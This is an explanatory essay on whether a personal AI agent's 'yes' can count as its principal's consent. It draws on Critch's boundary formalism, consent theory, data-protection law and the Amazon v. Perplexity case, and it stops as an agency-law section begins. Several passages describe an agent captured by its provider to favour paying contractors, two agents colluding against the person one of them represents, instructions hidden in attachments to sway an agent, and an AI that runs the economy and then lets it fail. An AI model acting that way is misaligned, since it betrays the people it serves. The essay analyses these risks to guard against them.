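# Delegating consent to AI agents that negotiate on a person's behalf

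## What a boundary is and what consent does to it

Delegated consent is permission that one party gives on another's behalf. A parent can give it for a child, and a lawyer can accept a settlement for a client. A personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person (its principal) in dealings with others, might give it too. It may deal with a counterparty agent, an AI system that acts for another person or an organisation. When the counterparty agent asks for something that needs the principal's permission, the personal agent can reply within seconds, while the principal is asleep or at work. It is unclear whether that reply counts as permission.

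Delegated consent matters to AI safety researchers because one proposal for making AI safe is to forbid AI systems from crossing people's boundaries (their bodies, homes, private information and ability to decide) unless those people consent. How well such a rule protects people depends heavily on what counts as consent. If a person's AI agent can consent for them, that agent and another AI system can together remove the restriction that protects the person. If agents can't consent, people have to answer every request themselves, and most will stop reading the requests once they get dozens a day.

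Maya, an invented tenant, lives next to a flat that a contractor is renovating. The contractor's agent asks Maya's agent to let the contractor drill on some evenings, with payment for the disturbance, send a repair robot into her flat for 30 minutes, and receive readings from her home sensors. Each request is for a boundary crossing, which is an effect that passes a person's boundary in either direction. The noise and the robot would enter Maya's home, while the data would leave it. Consent is Maya's act of permission, and it makes permissible a crossing that would otherwise wrong her.

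### Critch's definition

"Boundary" has a fairly exact meaning here, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed in a sequence of posts in 2022. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists those posts and related work. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) describes a boundary as an approximate causal separation of regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as a computer network. His examples are cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. An outside observer should be able to find a boundary in this sense, so a rule or social norm doesn't count just because somebody lays it down.

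The formal version splits the state of the whole world, at each moment, into four parts:

- the viscera V, which is the inside of the living system (for Maya, her organs and her thoughts);
- the active boundary A, the features that the viscera mostly control, which one can read as her actions;
- the passive boundary P, the features that the surroundings mostly control, which one can read as her perceptions;
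- the environment E, which is everything else.

Nothing falls outside the four parts and nothing counts twice. They need not be visibly separate regions of space.

If the separation were perfect, influence would enter only through P and leave only through A. Statisticians have a name for a layer of this kind, a Markov blanket: once you know the state of the blanket, knowing the outside tells you nothing more about the inside, and the other way round. Critch's version adds the two directions of traffic and asks the separation to hold only roughly. He then needs a way to say how roughly, and that is the job of two measures. The first is infiltration:

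Infil = Agg over t of Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the amount, in bits, by which learning Y would reduce your uncertainty about X if you already knew Z. It is zero when Y adds nothing. Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one number. It could be an average, an average that discounts later steps, or a maximum; Critch leaves the choice open. To see what the formula measures, suppose an observer knows everything about Maya at this moment, including her inside, actions and perceptions. If also knowing her surroundings would help the observer predict her inside and her actions a moment later, something got in without passing through her perceptions.

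Suppose Maya is asleep, and a stranger tosses a fair coin and, on heads, gives her a sedative with a needle too fine to feel. At that moment her inside, her actions and her perceptions are the same whichever way the coin fell, but the next moment she is drugged only if it landed heads. An observer who can't see the coin lacks exactly one bit of the information needed to predict her state, and seeing the coin would supply it, so that step carries one bit of infiltration. If her state matched the coin only nine times in ten, whichever way it fell, the figure would drop to about 0.53 bits.

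Now suppose the stranger knocks and tells her how the coin landed. This changes what she believes, and perhaps what she does that evening, but the infiltration is zero because the words reached her through her ears, which are part of P, and the observer already knew P. The infiltration is also zero if the stranger lies. Critch does state a norm for that case, that someone whom you let affect your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones, but the formula does not include it.

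Exfiltration is the counterpart for outward traffic:

Exfil = Agg over t of Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

The test for exfiltration is whether an observer who already knows Maya's actions, perceptions and surroundings could better predict what happens around her next by also knowing her internal state. A device that logged her heartbeat through the wall would produce exfiltration, but Maya reading out her own pulse over the phone would not, because speaking is an action and the observer already knows her actions.

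The contractor's requests fit these measures unevenly. Drilling noise reaches Maya through her ears, so it counts as little or no infiltration, however badly she sleeps. The robot's visit can count as infiltration if the living system is Maya together with her home, because the robot then changes the inside directly. If the system is only her body, a robot in her hallway remains part of the environment. Sensor readings count as exfiltration if the contractor takes them from the flat unasked, but not if Maya sends them. All three requests plainly need permission under the everyday idea of a crossing, so that idea is wider than what the formulas measure.

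### Why anyone wanted this as a safety rule

The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, saw boundaries as a basis for an AI safety criterion. He planned to confine very capable AI systems and use them only to produce plans for limited tasks, each of which people could verify against the written criterion. Writing down human values in full would be a vast undertaking, and he thought that relying on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it, shifted the responsibility elsewhere. In a January 2023 comment reprinted in the compilation, he said that "Defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" seemed more modest than human values and more natural than corrigibility.

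This idea rests on the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which davidad named in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The hypothesis is that there is some set of human-understandable features of possible futures such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes it highly likely that humanity survives. Boundary violations are the obvious candidate for these features. The post *Safety first* argues that preventing actively harmful outcomes is enough for safety, and with luck is easier than getting an AI system to want everything people want. Another post, *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, described boundaries as a minimal morality for the first powerful systems, and davidad replied that this was a fine picture of his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency". In March 2024 he added a note to his 2022 draft saying that his later programme,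 Safeguarded AI, had largely overtaken it, so the draft is better read as the origin of the idea than as a current plan.

Supporters of this modest approach acknowledged its limits. A system that only guards boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but curing cancer would be outside its role because cancer grows inside a person's Markov blanket. Clean air and clean water would probably need separate rules.

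A commenter on the compilation raised a harder case, in which an AI system takes over the running of the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to do it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone starves, though the system has invaded nobody. The compilation's author replied that if the system had promised its support under an agreement, breaking that agreement would be a kind of theft. This answer works only if there was an agreement. It also makes much of the theory depend on what people have consented to rather than on the boundary itself.

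### The surgeon, and the protocols nobody has written

Critch defines respecting a boundary as letting any approach to it depend on the consent of whoever is on the far side. His example of a norm that does this is "You should get my consent before entering my home." But neither formula has a term for consent, and davidad used the case of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut through her skin and remove a tumour to show why that matters. An overzealous protector of boundaries would see a blade about to enter a body and stop it. Without what he and Critch call boundary protocols, the patient could not call the protector off. Taken with the remark about cancer, this means the protector would block the surgeon, who is outside the boundary, and leave the tumour alone because it is inside.

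When a patient consents to surgery, the measured intrusion stays roughly the same, because what happens inside her body still depends on what the surgeon's hands do next. Her consent changes whether crossing her boundary wrongs her, so a protector needs to know about the consent separately from the measurement.

Critch came closest to a formal account of this with an example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. He gives each living system a decision rule, a function that takes its present viscera, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for its next viscera and actions. Because the rule leaves out the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Suppose Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA. If this leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and Bailey then opens its own membrane under that rule, Bailey's boundary has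 been crossed but not violated, because everything that happened followed Bailey's own rule.

This is a good start, but it is hard to apply to the hospital case. The patient is unconscious during the operation, so her decision rule is not running in any useful sense, and her consent has to outlast the state of mind in which she gave it. The paramecium test also misses a surgeon who lied to her about the diagnosis, because she heard the lie through her ordinary senses and her decision rule processed it normally. A working protocol would have to record who consented, to what and for how long, and include some account of what makes consent void.

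Refusal needs protecting too. Critch first brought boundaries into bargaining theory, where a standard model of negotiation starts from a fixed disagreement point, the outcome each side falls back on if the talks fail. In practice, one side can often make the other's fallback worse during the talks. Critch suggested that boundaries keep the fallback stable, because people can walk away when they have a home to return to. Maya's fallback is an evening without drilling, a flat with no robot in it and sensor data that stay where they are. If the contractor could take those from her for refusing, her agreement would not mean much as permission.

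Before the first of two workshops on boundaries in 2024, davidad said that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols would be strictly better than his own approach if it worked out, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details. He hoped Critch might write some down. It seems that no one has done so since. The second workshop set out to develop the mathematics of boundaries and spent much of its time on control theory. One of its organisers became interested in a different problem, how to carry the definition of a violation from one scientific model to another. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) belongs to a line of work on finding Markov blankets in data, which is a different task from recording permissions.

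### Where a personal agent sits

The surgeon's patient and Bailey the paramecium consent for themselves. Suppose instead that Maya's personal agent consents for her. Which of the four parts of the world does the agent belong to? The answer below is derived from Critch's definition, but neither Critch nor davidad claims it, so it depends on the derivation being sound.

The natural first guess is that Maya's agent is part of her environment, since it probably runs on a server that belongs to its provider, the company that builds or runs it, and the provider is part of her surroundings. On this reading, when the contractor's agent asks whether the robot may come in and Maya's agent says yes, one part of the environment has answered another. Nothing Maya controls has acted, and her decision rule has not let the robot in. The agent's yes is therefore not consent, even if it accurately predicts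 what she would have said, and the robot's visit is on a par with one that the contractor arranged by forging her signature.

The alternative is to count the agent as part of Maya's active boundary, along with her voice and her hands. When the agent says yes, Maya has acted, much as she acts when she signs with a pen. This reading also gives the agent some protection, because tampering with it counts as infiltration of Maya. Suppose the contractor breaks into the agent and rewrites its instructions so that it accepts every request. The agent's next action then depends on something in the environment, even for an observer who already knew everything about Maya, her agent and her perceptions. The formula captures this dependence through the term Aₜ₊₁.

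The measure detects tampering only when it bypasses the agent's inbox. The agent has to read messages, and the formula's only place for inputs is P, so the inbox must count as part of P. Otherwise, every ordinary message from the contractor would register as an attack. But then, as with the stranger's lie at the door, the measure misses a message that sways the agent with a false claim or an instruction hidden in an attachment.

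A worse problem is capture, in which a personal agent serves its provider or some other party instead of its principal. Suppose nobody tampers with Maya's agent, but the provider built it to favour contractors who pay the provider a commission. The bias is part of the agent's present state, so Aₜ already includes it. The agent's next action follows from Vₜ, Aₜ and Pₜ by some fixed rule f, so knowing the state of the environment doesn't improve the prediction of that action, whatever f is. If Maya's inside is otherwise undisturbed, infiltration is zero at every step for as long as she keeps the agent, even when it lets in robots she would have turned away. Infiltration doesn't measure this disloyalty because the formula doesn't compare f with what Maya wants.

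Starting the measurement earlier, when Maya installs the agent, would not reveal the bias. Installation moves the provider's code from the environment into her active boundary, and that step can register, but installing a loyal agent registers in the same way. The number measures how far her new state depends on what the provider shipped, not whose interests the code serves. If the provider steered the agent by remote command, each command that bypassed the inbox would register anew, but a bias built in before shipping would not register again after installation.

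A defender of the definition could reply that the active boundary consists of features that the viscera *mostly control*, so perhaps a disloyal agent never qualified and its yes was never Maya's. But control may not divide so neatly. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the mathematical foundations of agency and otherwise admired Critch's work, questioned the split into active and passive parts. Critch replied that one could apportion control with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant still doubted that the two categories were natural, and expected some parts of a boundary to seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. "Neither" roughly describes an agent with a built-in bias, since Maya did not put the bias there and nothing in her surroundings is operating it now. Even if the defender's reply succeeds, it makes the validity of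 each yes depend on how loyal the agent is, which the contractor can't see from outside and Maya probably can't see either.

In work on human–computer interaction, the boundary can move. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) applies Markov blankets to people and their software. On this view, tools can extend a person's blanket outward, as a craftsman's tools do. But a user who hands over some autonomy to an intelligent tool "pulls in" the blanket, because the user no longer controls certain actions or attends to certain signals. If Maya approves each reply about the drilling before it goes out, the agent is inside her boundary, much as a pen would be. If she lets it judge for itself whether the repair robot may come in, it drifts outside, and its yes comes closer to being no consent at all. This is a problem because the agent is most useful to her when she isn't watching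 it. The paper suggests that these shifts could be detected from data on how people use a system, but says it is not yet clear how to build a chosen boundary into one.

The same gap exists for information going out. Maya's agent will know things about her, such as the lowest payment she would accept for an evening of drilling. If it tells the contractor's agent that figure, the information leaves through her active boundary, exactly as if she had said it aloud, so it doesn't count as exfiltration. Two agents could collude against a person one of them represents using only messages that count as that person's own speech.

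The agent can therefore consent for Maya only if it counts as part of her, but that is also when Critch's measures are least able to protect her from it. Anyone checking whether the agent is loyal has to look beyond those measures to what the provider built into it and how it answers requests when the contractor's interests differ from Maya's.

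## Deciding which permissions can be delegated

Critch's formulas have no term for consent, so they can't settle whether Maya's agent is able to give it. Moral and legal philosophers have a fuller account, in which consent is a normative power, meaning an ability to change what others may do to you by an act meant to change it. When Maya says yes, the contractor's duty to keep his robot out of her flat lapses for 30 minutes because she meant it to. If she moved out, he would no longer need her permission for the robot, but only as a side effect. Moving out isn't consent, since she wouldn't be doing it to let him in.

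Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people consent when they act believing three things: that the act will change what another person may do, that it will have this effect because they act with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. Heidi Hurd argues in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) that to consent is to intend the other person's act, whether or not you show it. Tom Dougherty, in *The Scope of Consent* (2021), holds instead that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how others act. Its scope, the acts it covers, then depends on the evidence that bears on how to interpret that behaviour.

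The disagreement matters more when an agent communicates a person's decisions. Suppose Maya has decided to allow the drilling but not the robot, and her agent misreads her and accepts both. On Hurd's view, nobody has consented to the robot, and the contractor can plead only an honest mistake. On Dougherty's view, the answer probably depends on what Maya did to present the agent as speaking for her. If she told the contractor to settle everything with the agent, he has a much better claim that the permission was real.

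### Three ways of saying yes

An agent can relay Maya's decision after she reads the contractor's request. It can apply standing consent, which is permission Maya gave in advance for a described class of crossings. Or it can exercise discretionary consent, using its own judgement to decide within its mandate, which is the full set of instructions and limits under which it acts.

We can test who holds the power to decide by supposing that another honest and competent agent, with the same instructions and facts, replaces the first. The replacement makes no difference if Maya has already decided, or if she has set a precise rule, such as allowing drilling on weekdays until 20:00, on at most two evenings a week, for at least £40 an evening. Under that rule, any competent agent will accept a first request for Tuesday from 18:00 to 19:30 at £45. But if her instruction is to accept "a reasonable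 amount of drilling for a fair price", two honest agents may well give different answers. The answer then depends on something other than Maya's will and the facts, even if she thinks of her instruction as a rule.

A person who holds a power can often confer it on someone else, as people do when they sign a power of attorney. On Raz's account, though, whoever exercises the power must have beliefs about how the act will affect other people's duties. It is contested whether AI systems have beliefs at all, so an agent's approval may not count as consent. It could instead serve as a condition that a person attaches to their own consent. If Maya tells a contractor he may come in whenever a green light shows in her window, she is the one who consents, in advance, and the light is only the condition.

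European law comes close to this reading. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that European law treats an AI agent as only a means of expressing a person's will, so a person always consents. Rida sorts agents into four levels, from one that fills a shopping cart and waits for an explicit yes to one that compares, books, pays and forwards the invoice by itself. These levels measure how much the agent does, not who decides. An agent that makes a long chain of purchases under precise rules can leave more of the decisions to its user than one told to renew a single subscription if it still seems worth having.

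The green-light reading treats discretionary consent as a very broad standing consent, in which Maya permits in advance whatever her agent approves. This preserves the form of consent, but its breadth is a problem. On Hurd's view, Maya must have intended the contractor's act, and if she never imagined a robot in her hallway, she has only a general intention to go along with her agent. Dougherty's view is more permissive, since appointing the agent publicly expresses her will. But telling an agent to deal with the noise from next door is poor evidence that she would let a robot in. Discretionary consent can therefore be real, but it gets weaker the further an approval is from anything she had in mind.

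Maya keeps the formal right to overrule her agent, but she can't always use it. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and list what a human overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. If the robot arrives while Maya is on a plane, she has only the authority, so in practice the agent decides.

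### The case for letting agents answer

People have never had time to consider every request for their consent. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Hardly anyone reads these policies, so a person without an agent often agrees to terms they haven't seen. An agent that had read the policy and compared it with the person's instructions would probably serve them better.

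A second argument, from economists, starts with Ronald Coase's point that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off. Usually, finding each other, haggling and enforcing the deal costs too much. Suppose an evening of drilling is worth £120 to the contractor and Maya would put up with it for £50. Any price in between benefits both, and they share a gain of £70. If reaching an agreement takes more than £70 worth of their time, they won't reach one, and the building falls back on a blanket rule such as no drilling after 18:00.

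In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that agents could nearly eliminate these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay imagines agents that know you will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. If your child has asthma, your agent quotes diesel lorries a higher price for using your street, and their agents decide whether to pay or take another route. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues reach a similar view in *The Coasean Singularity*. They break transaction costs into learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and expect agents to be able to do all of this very cheaply. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people in the digital and physical worlds.

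So far, there has been mostly argument and little measurement of which permissions can be delegated. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which agents introduce attendees of an event to each other, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Agents that do these tasks well may still handle requests to enter somebody's home badly.

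Shahidi and colleagues give a reason to expect such unevenness. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent only has to learn that trade-off. A buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors in reporting them can add up. Drilling resembles the sale, because Maya cares mostly about the price and the hours. Letting in a robot is more like the purchase, because she may care whether the cat is shut away, what is lying on the table, who is visiting and what the camera keeps. She can't specify every such case in advance, and her agent may misread the ones she does. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn when to act and when to defer to the principal, which here means escalating the decision to Maya.

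Efficient bargaining can also work against consent. Krier worries about residents who demand absurd prices to block a building, and proposes that people who do this repeatedly lose voting weight or pay a charge based on the price they claim. This may be fair for a disputed building, but for access to someone's body or bedroom, the charge would amount to a fee for saying no, and a permission means little if the person couldn't afford to withhold it. Krier reserves some community matters for equal votes instead of payment, but a majority of Maya's neighbours can't consent on her behalf to a robot in her flat.

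### What people lose when they stop choosing

An agent that chooses well may still take something from its principal, if choosing is itself part of what autonomy protects. In *The End of Shopping*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher make this case for purchases. They warn in the abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, that delegation could diminish consumer agency and erode social connection even while it optimises what people buy. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, an article for general readers, Bartholomew (2026) gives the examples of buying fair-trade coffee on principle and making the effort to work out what a friend would like. If an agent chooses the gift, the giver has not made that effort, even if the friend likes the present.

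Bartholomew also cites an experiment on travel bookings in which some participants, once they learned that their choices could be predicted, deliberately picked trips that didn't match their stated preferences. They seem to have wanted to choose for themselves even if it meant a worse trip, which counts against the view that an accurate agent removes the objection. But this is only one experiment, and telling people that they are predictable may provoke them in a way that an assistant that doesn't mention it wouldn't. Bartholomew and Becher (2026), in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, add a social worry. Consumer spending cultivates habits of evaluation and judgement that people use in the rest of life, and those habits presumably need practice.

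One reply is that people don't choose freely now. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that websites already steer their users' attention for profit, so the fair comparison is between an agent and that steering. An agent that pursued the goals a person endorses on reflection would add to her autonomy, but it might also steer her. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, addresses this worry by proposing that the law first make sure consumers have such help and then make sure the agent is trustworthy or loyal.

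A perfectly loyal agent can still deprive the giver of choosing a present, so loyalty doesn't answer that objection. A better answer is that people care more about making some choices themselves than others. A ninth reply about humidity readings expresses little of the person sending it. If Maya delegates those replies but keeps presents and house guests for herself, she has made her own decision about what deserves her attention. Shoppers already seem to draw a similar line. Many report using some AI help, but in a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company, which Bartholomew cites, most said they wouldn't want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. The objection still holds for choices that a person cares about making herself, which often include who comes into her home.

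### Permissions people have to give themselves

Some permissions cannot be delegated to anyone. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets courts and appointed attorneys make many decisions for adults who can't decide for themselves, but it does not let anyone consent to sex or marriage on their behalf or cast their vote. Many legal systems have similar rules, and the reasons for them differ.

Consent to sex has to follow what the person wants at the time, and she must be able to withdraw it at any moment. This rules out advance consent as well as delegated consent. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that a person can't consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while she is unconscious. So an agent couldn't rely on consent the principal gave earlier. The other party also ought to care whether she wants sex, and an agent's approval can't make her want it.

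Marriage is different because the couple take on obligations to each other, and neither can do so by having a third party pick the spouse. Montana does permit marriage by proxy, in which a stand-in says the words for someone absent, but the stand-in only conveys a decision that person has already made. Most places don't allow even this, and one good reason to require attendance is that it gives an official the chance to notice that someone is under pressure.

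British voters can appoint a proxy and tell the proxy how to vote, though the secret ballot prevents them from checking that the proxy complied. The law limits how many people one proxy may vote on behalf of, which protects everybody else. If a single provider's agents voted on behalf of a million people, the provider would in effect hold a million votes, which would be dangerous even if all of those people were satisfied. The same reasoning applies wherever many small permissions add up to power over people who gave no permission.

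The reasons for limiting delegation of medical consent are that patients need information about the risks and that treatment can be irreversible. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided that doctors must make sure patients know the material risks of a treatment so that they can weigh those risks themselves. Under English law, an attorney for health matters can act only once the patient has lost the capacity to decide, and can give or refuse consent to life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing the attorney expressly says so. An attorney for property, by contrast, can sell a person's house with her permission while she still has capacity.

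None of these reasons is specific to software or applies to every boundary crossing. The robot's visit mildly raises the concern about present will, since Maya may change her mind when she hears it in the hallway. Evening drilling raises almost none of these concerns, unless the contractor's agent is collecting permissions from the whole street.

### Why a personal agent is not a surrogate

Medicine has long relied on surrogates, usually relatives, to decide for patients who can't. The two main standards for these decisions are substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen given her values and history, and best interests, which means choosing what would be good for her. American practice commonly follows the patient's own written instructions if there are any, then substituted judgement, then best interests if nobody knows what she would have wanted. England's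 Mental Capacity Act makes best interests the rule, but requires whoever decides to consider the patient's past and present wishes.

A surrogate has the authority to use substituted judgement, which means predicting what a patient would choose, because the patient can't choose for herself. Even then, the prediction is second best to her own choice, partly because surrogates often predict wrongly. A personal agent that has learned Maya's preferences can make a similar prediction, but it doesn't have the surrogate's authority, because Maya is only asleep and can make the choice herself when she wakes at seven.

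Suppose the contractor's agent has its own excellent model of Maya, trained on years of correspondence, and the model predicts that she would agree to let the robot in. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't give the contractor permission to send the robot in. If it did, the contractor wouldn't need to ask Maya or her agent. Her agent's yes can count only because she appointed the agent and described what it may agree to.

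The best-interests standard fits even worse. A competent adult may refuse things that would do her good, for poor reasons or for none. If Maya has said that no robot may enter, an agent that admits one to fix her dripping tap has wronged her, however much she needed the tap fixed. If she collapsed in the flat, someone would then have to decide for her, but appointing an agent to handle noise and repairs does not make it her medical surrogate.

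### Personal data

Agents will be asked for consent most often under data protection law. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and the UK has kept its own version of the regulation. The person has to know at least who wants the data and what for.

If Maya's agent only relays a decision she has made, this raises no new difficulty. Standing consent can also be valid if the rule is narrow, such as letting the contractor read the humidity sensor until the end of June to check for leaks. Maya knows the recipient, the data and the purpose, and the agent only has to recognise a request that matches. Discretionary consent is much harder to fit within the regulation. If she tells the agent to share readings with anyone it finds trustworthy, she can't name the recipients or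 the purposes, so her consent is hard to call specific or informed. The agent might be informed on her behalf, but the regulation doesn't expressly let a competent adult's software consent for them. It does let a parent consent for a young child who uses online services, so its drafters could provide for one party's consent on behalf of another when they wanted to. The omission doesn't prove that such consent is void, but anyone relying on it takes a risk.

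Default settings raise a related problem. In a 2019 case about the company Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box on a website does not show consent, because the user may never have noticed it. Consent given through an agent looks very similar if the provider has set the agent to share sensor data unless told otherwise. Rida adds that mistake, fraud and duress can still void consent expressed by an agent. A faulty recommendation might cause the mistake, and duress might arise when people can't use a service without the assistant.

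In a January 2026 report, the UK Information Commissioner's Office holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the AI agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also warns that organisations may define the purposes of processing too broadly in order to accommodate open-ended tasks. The contractor therefore keeps his own duties when he deals through an agent. If he relies on consent, he has to be able to show that Maya gave it, and a log showing that two programs agreed may not be enough. He could sometimes rely on another legal basis, such as when the data is necessary to perform a contract, and then he wouldn't need consent from her agent.

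### Is "no" safer to delegate than "yes"?

An agent that may only refuse seems unable to do much damage. If it wrongly refuses the contractor, the boundary stays where it was and he can ask again, whereas Maya can't undo a visit that an agent wrongly permitted. A refusal also often exercises no power, because the contractor already had a duty to keep out and "no" doesn't change it. Even an agent with no authority can truthfully report that Maya hasn't given permission.

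All this assumes that leaving things as they are does no harm. Suppose water is coming through the wall, the contractor's robot could close a valve in Maya's kitchen, and Maya is on a three-hour flight. If her agent refuses permission, the water will ruin her floor and the ceiling of the flat below. Krier describes a neighbour in labour who needs a clear road to the hospital, and everyone's agents waive their usual charge to let her through. An agent that insisted on payment could get someone hurt.

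Refusals can also do slow damage that nobody notices. Suppose Maya's agent turns down every evening slot the contractor offers, so he drills during the day and takes three weeks longer. Maya has just moved to night shifts and sleeps during the day, so she would have preferred the evenings, but she may never learn that he offered them.

Similarly, English law lets a patient refuse most treatments in advance by word of mouth, but a refusal that could endanger her life must be written, signed and witnessed. An agent's latitude should also depend on how bad each mistake would be and how long the decision can wait. The agent needs authority to withdraw an earlier permission or permanently reject an offer, just as it does to grant permission, because these refusals also change Maya's position. In most other cases, it can answer "not yet" and escalate, which withholds permission without losing the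 offer.

### Whose boundary is it?

Maya's consent releases the contractor only from duties he owes to her. Suppose she has a flatmate. The robot would also enter the flatmate's home, its camera would film anyone there, and sensor readings that show when the flat is empty would reveal both women's habits. On a similar question, the US Supreme Court held in *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) that police may not search a home without a warrant on one occupant's consent while another occupant is present and refuses. The family upstairs will also hear the drilling, so two agents can agree on terms that suit Maya and the contractor but still wrong a family that neither agent represents. Krier's scheme allows for this in principle, since the lorry also pays the neighbours and a developer must find a price that every homeowner would accept, but it works only if all these people have agents or somebody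 asks them.

The American lawsuit *Amazon v. Perplexity* depends on a related question, whether a customer's permission can substitute for the website's. The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, can log into a user's Amazon account and shop there on the user's instructions. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon said before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon detect and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

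On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The assistant's users had given it permission, but in the judge's view this did not override Amazon's refusal. She relied on a 2016 appeal decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the court in that case required permission both from Facebook's users, who controlled their own data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The appeals court put the March order on hold a week later (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

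The Ninth Circuit appeals court then threw out the injunction on 4 August, on grounds that leave the two-permission rule intact. It found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The assistant works in the browser on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never communicate with Amazon's, so the court treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the opinion's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This fits the green-light reading of an agent's yes, although the judges confined their holding to the meaning of "access" in the hacking statutes. They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrides a user's permission, and a footnote leaves Amazon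 free to regulate its users through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that the result could differ for an agent under its maker's closer control, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly.

On 10 September, an appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a federal judge in the underlying suit had narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

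Some writers would go further than the Ninth Circuit and discount the site's objection. They treat a site that admits a user but bars her agent as objecting to her choice of tool. Pattison and colleagues argue that a user entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, because the agent claims no entitlement beyond hers. They would let platforms restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means. Wu would presume that the agent's maker inherits the user's authorisation while the agent is carrying out the user's task.

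That may be fair to a large shop that is open to the public, but it would be a bad rule for homes. If Maya agreed to let the contractor in to look at a pipe, the rule would allow him to send his robot instead, since the robot would be relying only on the permission she gave him. Maya may well be willing to let in the contractor but not his robot. She doesn't have to show that the robot would cause concrete harm, because she doesn't owe anyone a reason for refusing entry to her own home.

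### Maya's three requests

Evening drilling suits standing consent because the noise ends when the drill stops, and Maya can learn from one bad evening what to change before the next. She can set the hours, a weekly limit and a minimum price, and could safely leave the agent some discretion to bargain above the minimum or swap a Tuesday for a Thursday. The agent's consent covers only what the contractor owes to Maya, so he still has to ask the people upstairs.

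Maya herself should consent to the robot's first visit, as should her flatmate if she has one, and the agent should only relay that consent. Once she has seen what the robot does, she might give standing consent for it to return for the same task while she is at home. The agent should not decide on its own to admit other machines. If water is coming through the wall, the agent should ring her at once and keep ringing instead of sending a refusal. She can decide beforehand what it should do if she doesn't answer.

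Permission to share sensor readings should have the narrowest terms, even though sharing them disrupts Maya's day the least. She can let the agent share humidity data with this contractor, only for finding leaks, until the work ends. The agent should not extend that permission to data on electricity use or on when the flat is occupied, whatever the contractor offers, because he can copy the data and she can't get every copy back.

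## Agency law as a model, and where it stops fitting

If Maya lets her agent settle the evening drilling, the contractor needs to know whether the agent's consent binds her. Courts have faced the same question about human go-betweens for centuries, and their answers make up the law of agency. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts rely on it heavily, though it isn't a statute, and English law has most of the same doctrines.

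Lawyers use "agent" for a person who has agreed to act for someone else, and Maya's software isn't a person. The doctrines are easier to follow if we start by treating her software as a human assistant.

### How one person's act binds another

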